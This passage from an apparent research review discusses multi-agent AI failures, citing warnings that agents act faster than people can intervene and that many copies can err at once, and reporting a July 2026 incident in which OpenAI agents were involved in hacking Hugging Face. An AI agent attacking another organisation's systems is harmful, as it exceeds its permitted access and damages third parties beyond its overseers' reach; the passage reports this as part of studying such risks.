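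Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can act faster than people can intervene, and that many copies of one agent can make the same mistake at once. Their report mainly analyses what could go wrong, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen. But harm across organisational boundaries has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents were involved in a hacking incident at another company, Hugging Face. Michael and Roesner cite the report of METR and Redwood Research's investigation into the incident.

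The workshop and interview findings described earlier contain almost nothing about such failures. The closest finding is that the IBM developers worried about errors and delays building up across components, but these were problems within one product. The Singapore principles include multi-agent stability, but it came from documents. Participants may have raised the subject without researchers reporting it.

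They may also have had little experience to draw on. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry in 2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, apart from coding agents that delegate parts of a task. Agents also interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents and calendars, and consumers' own agents are starting to contact companies' customer services. The invented company's agent answers routine mail, so it could exchange mail with other agents from its first day.
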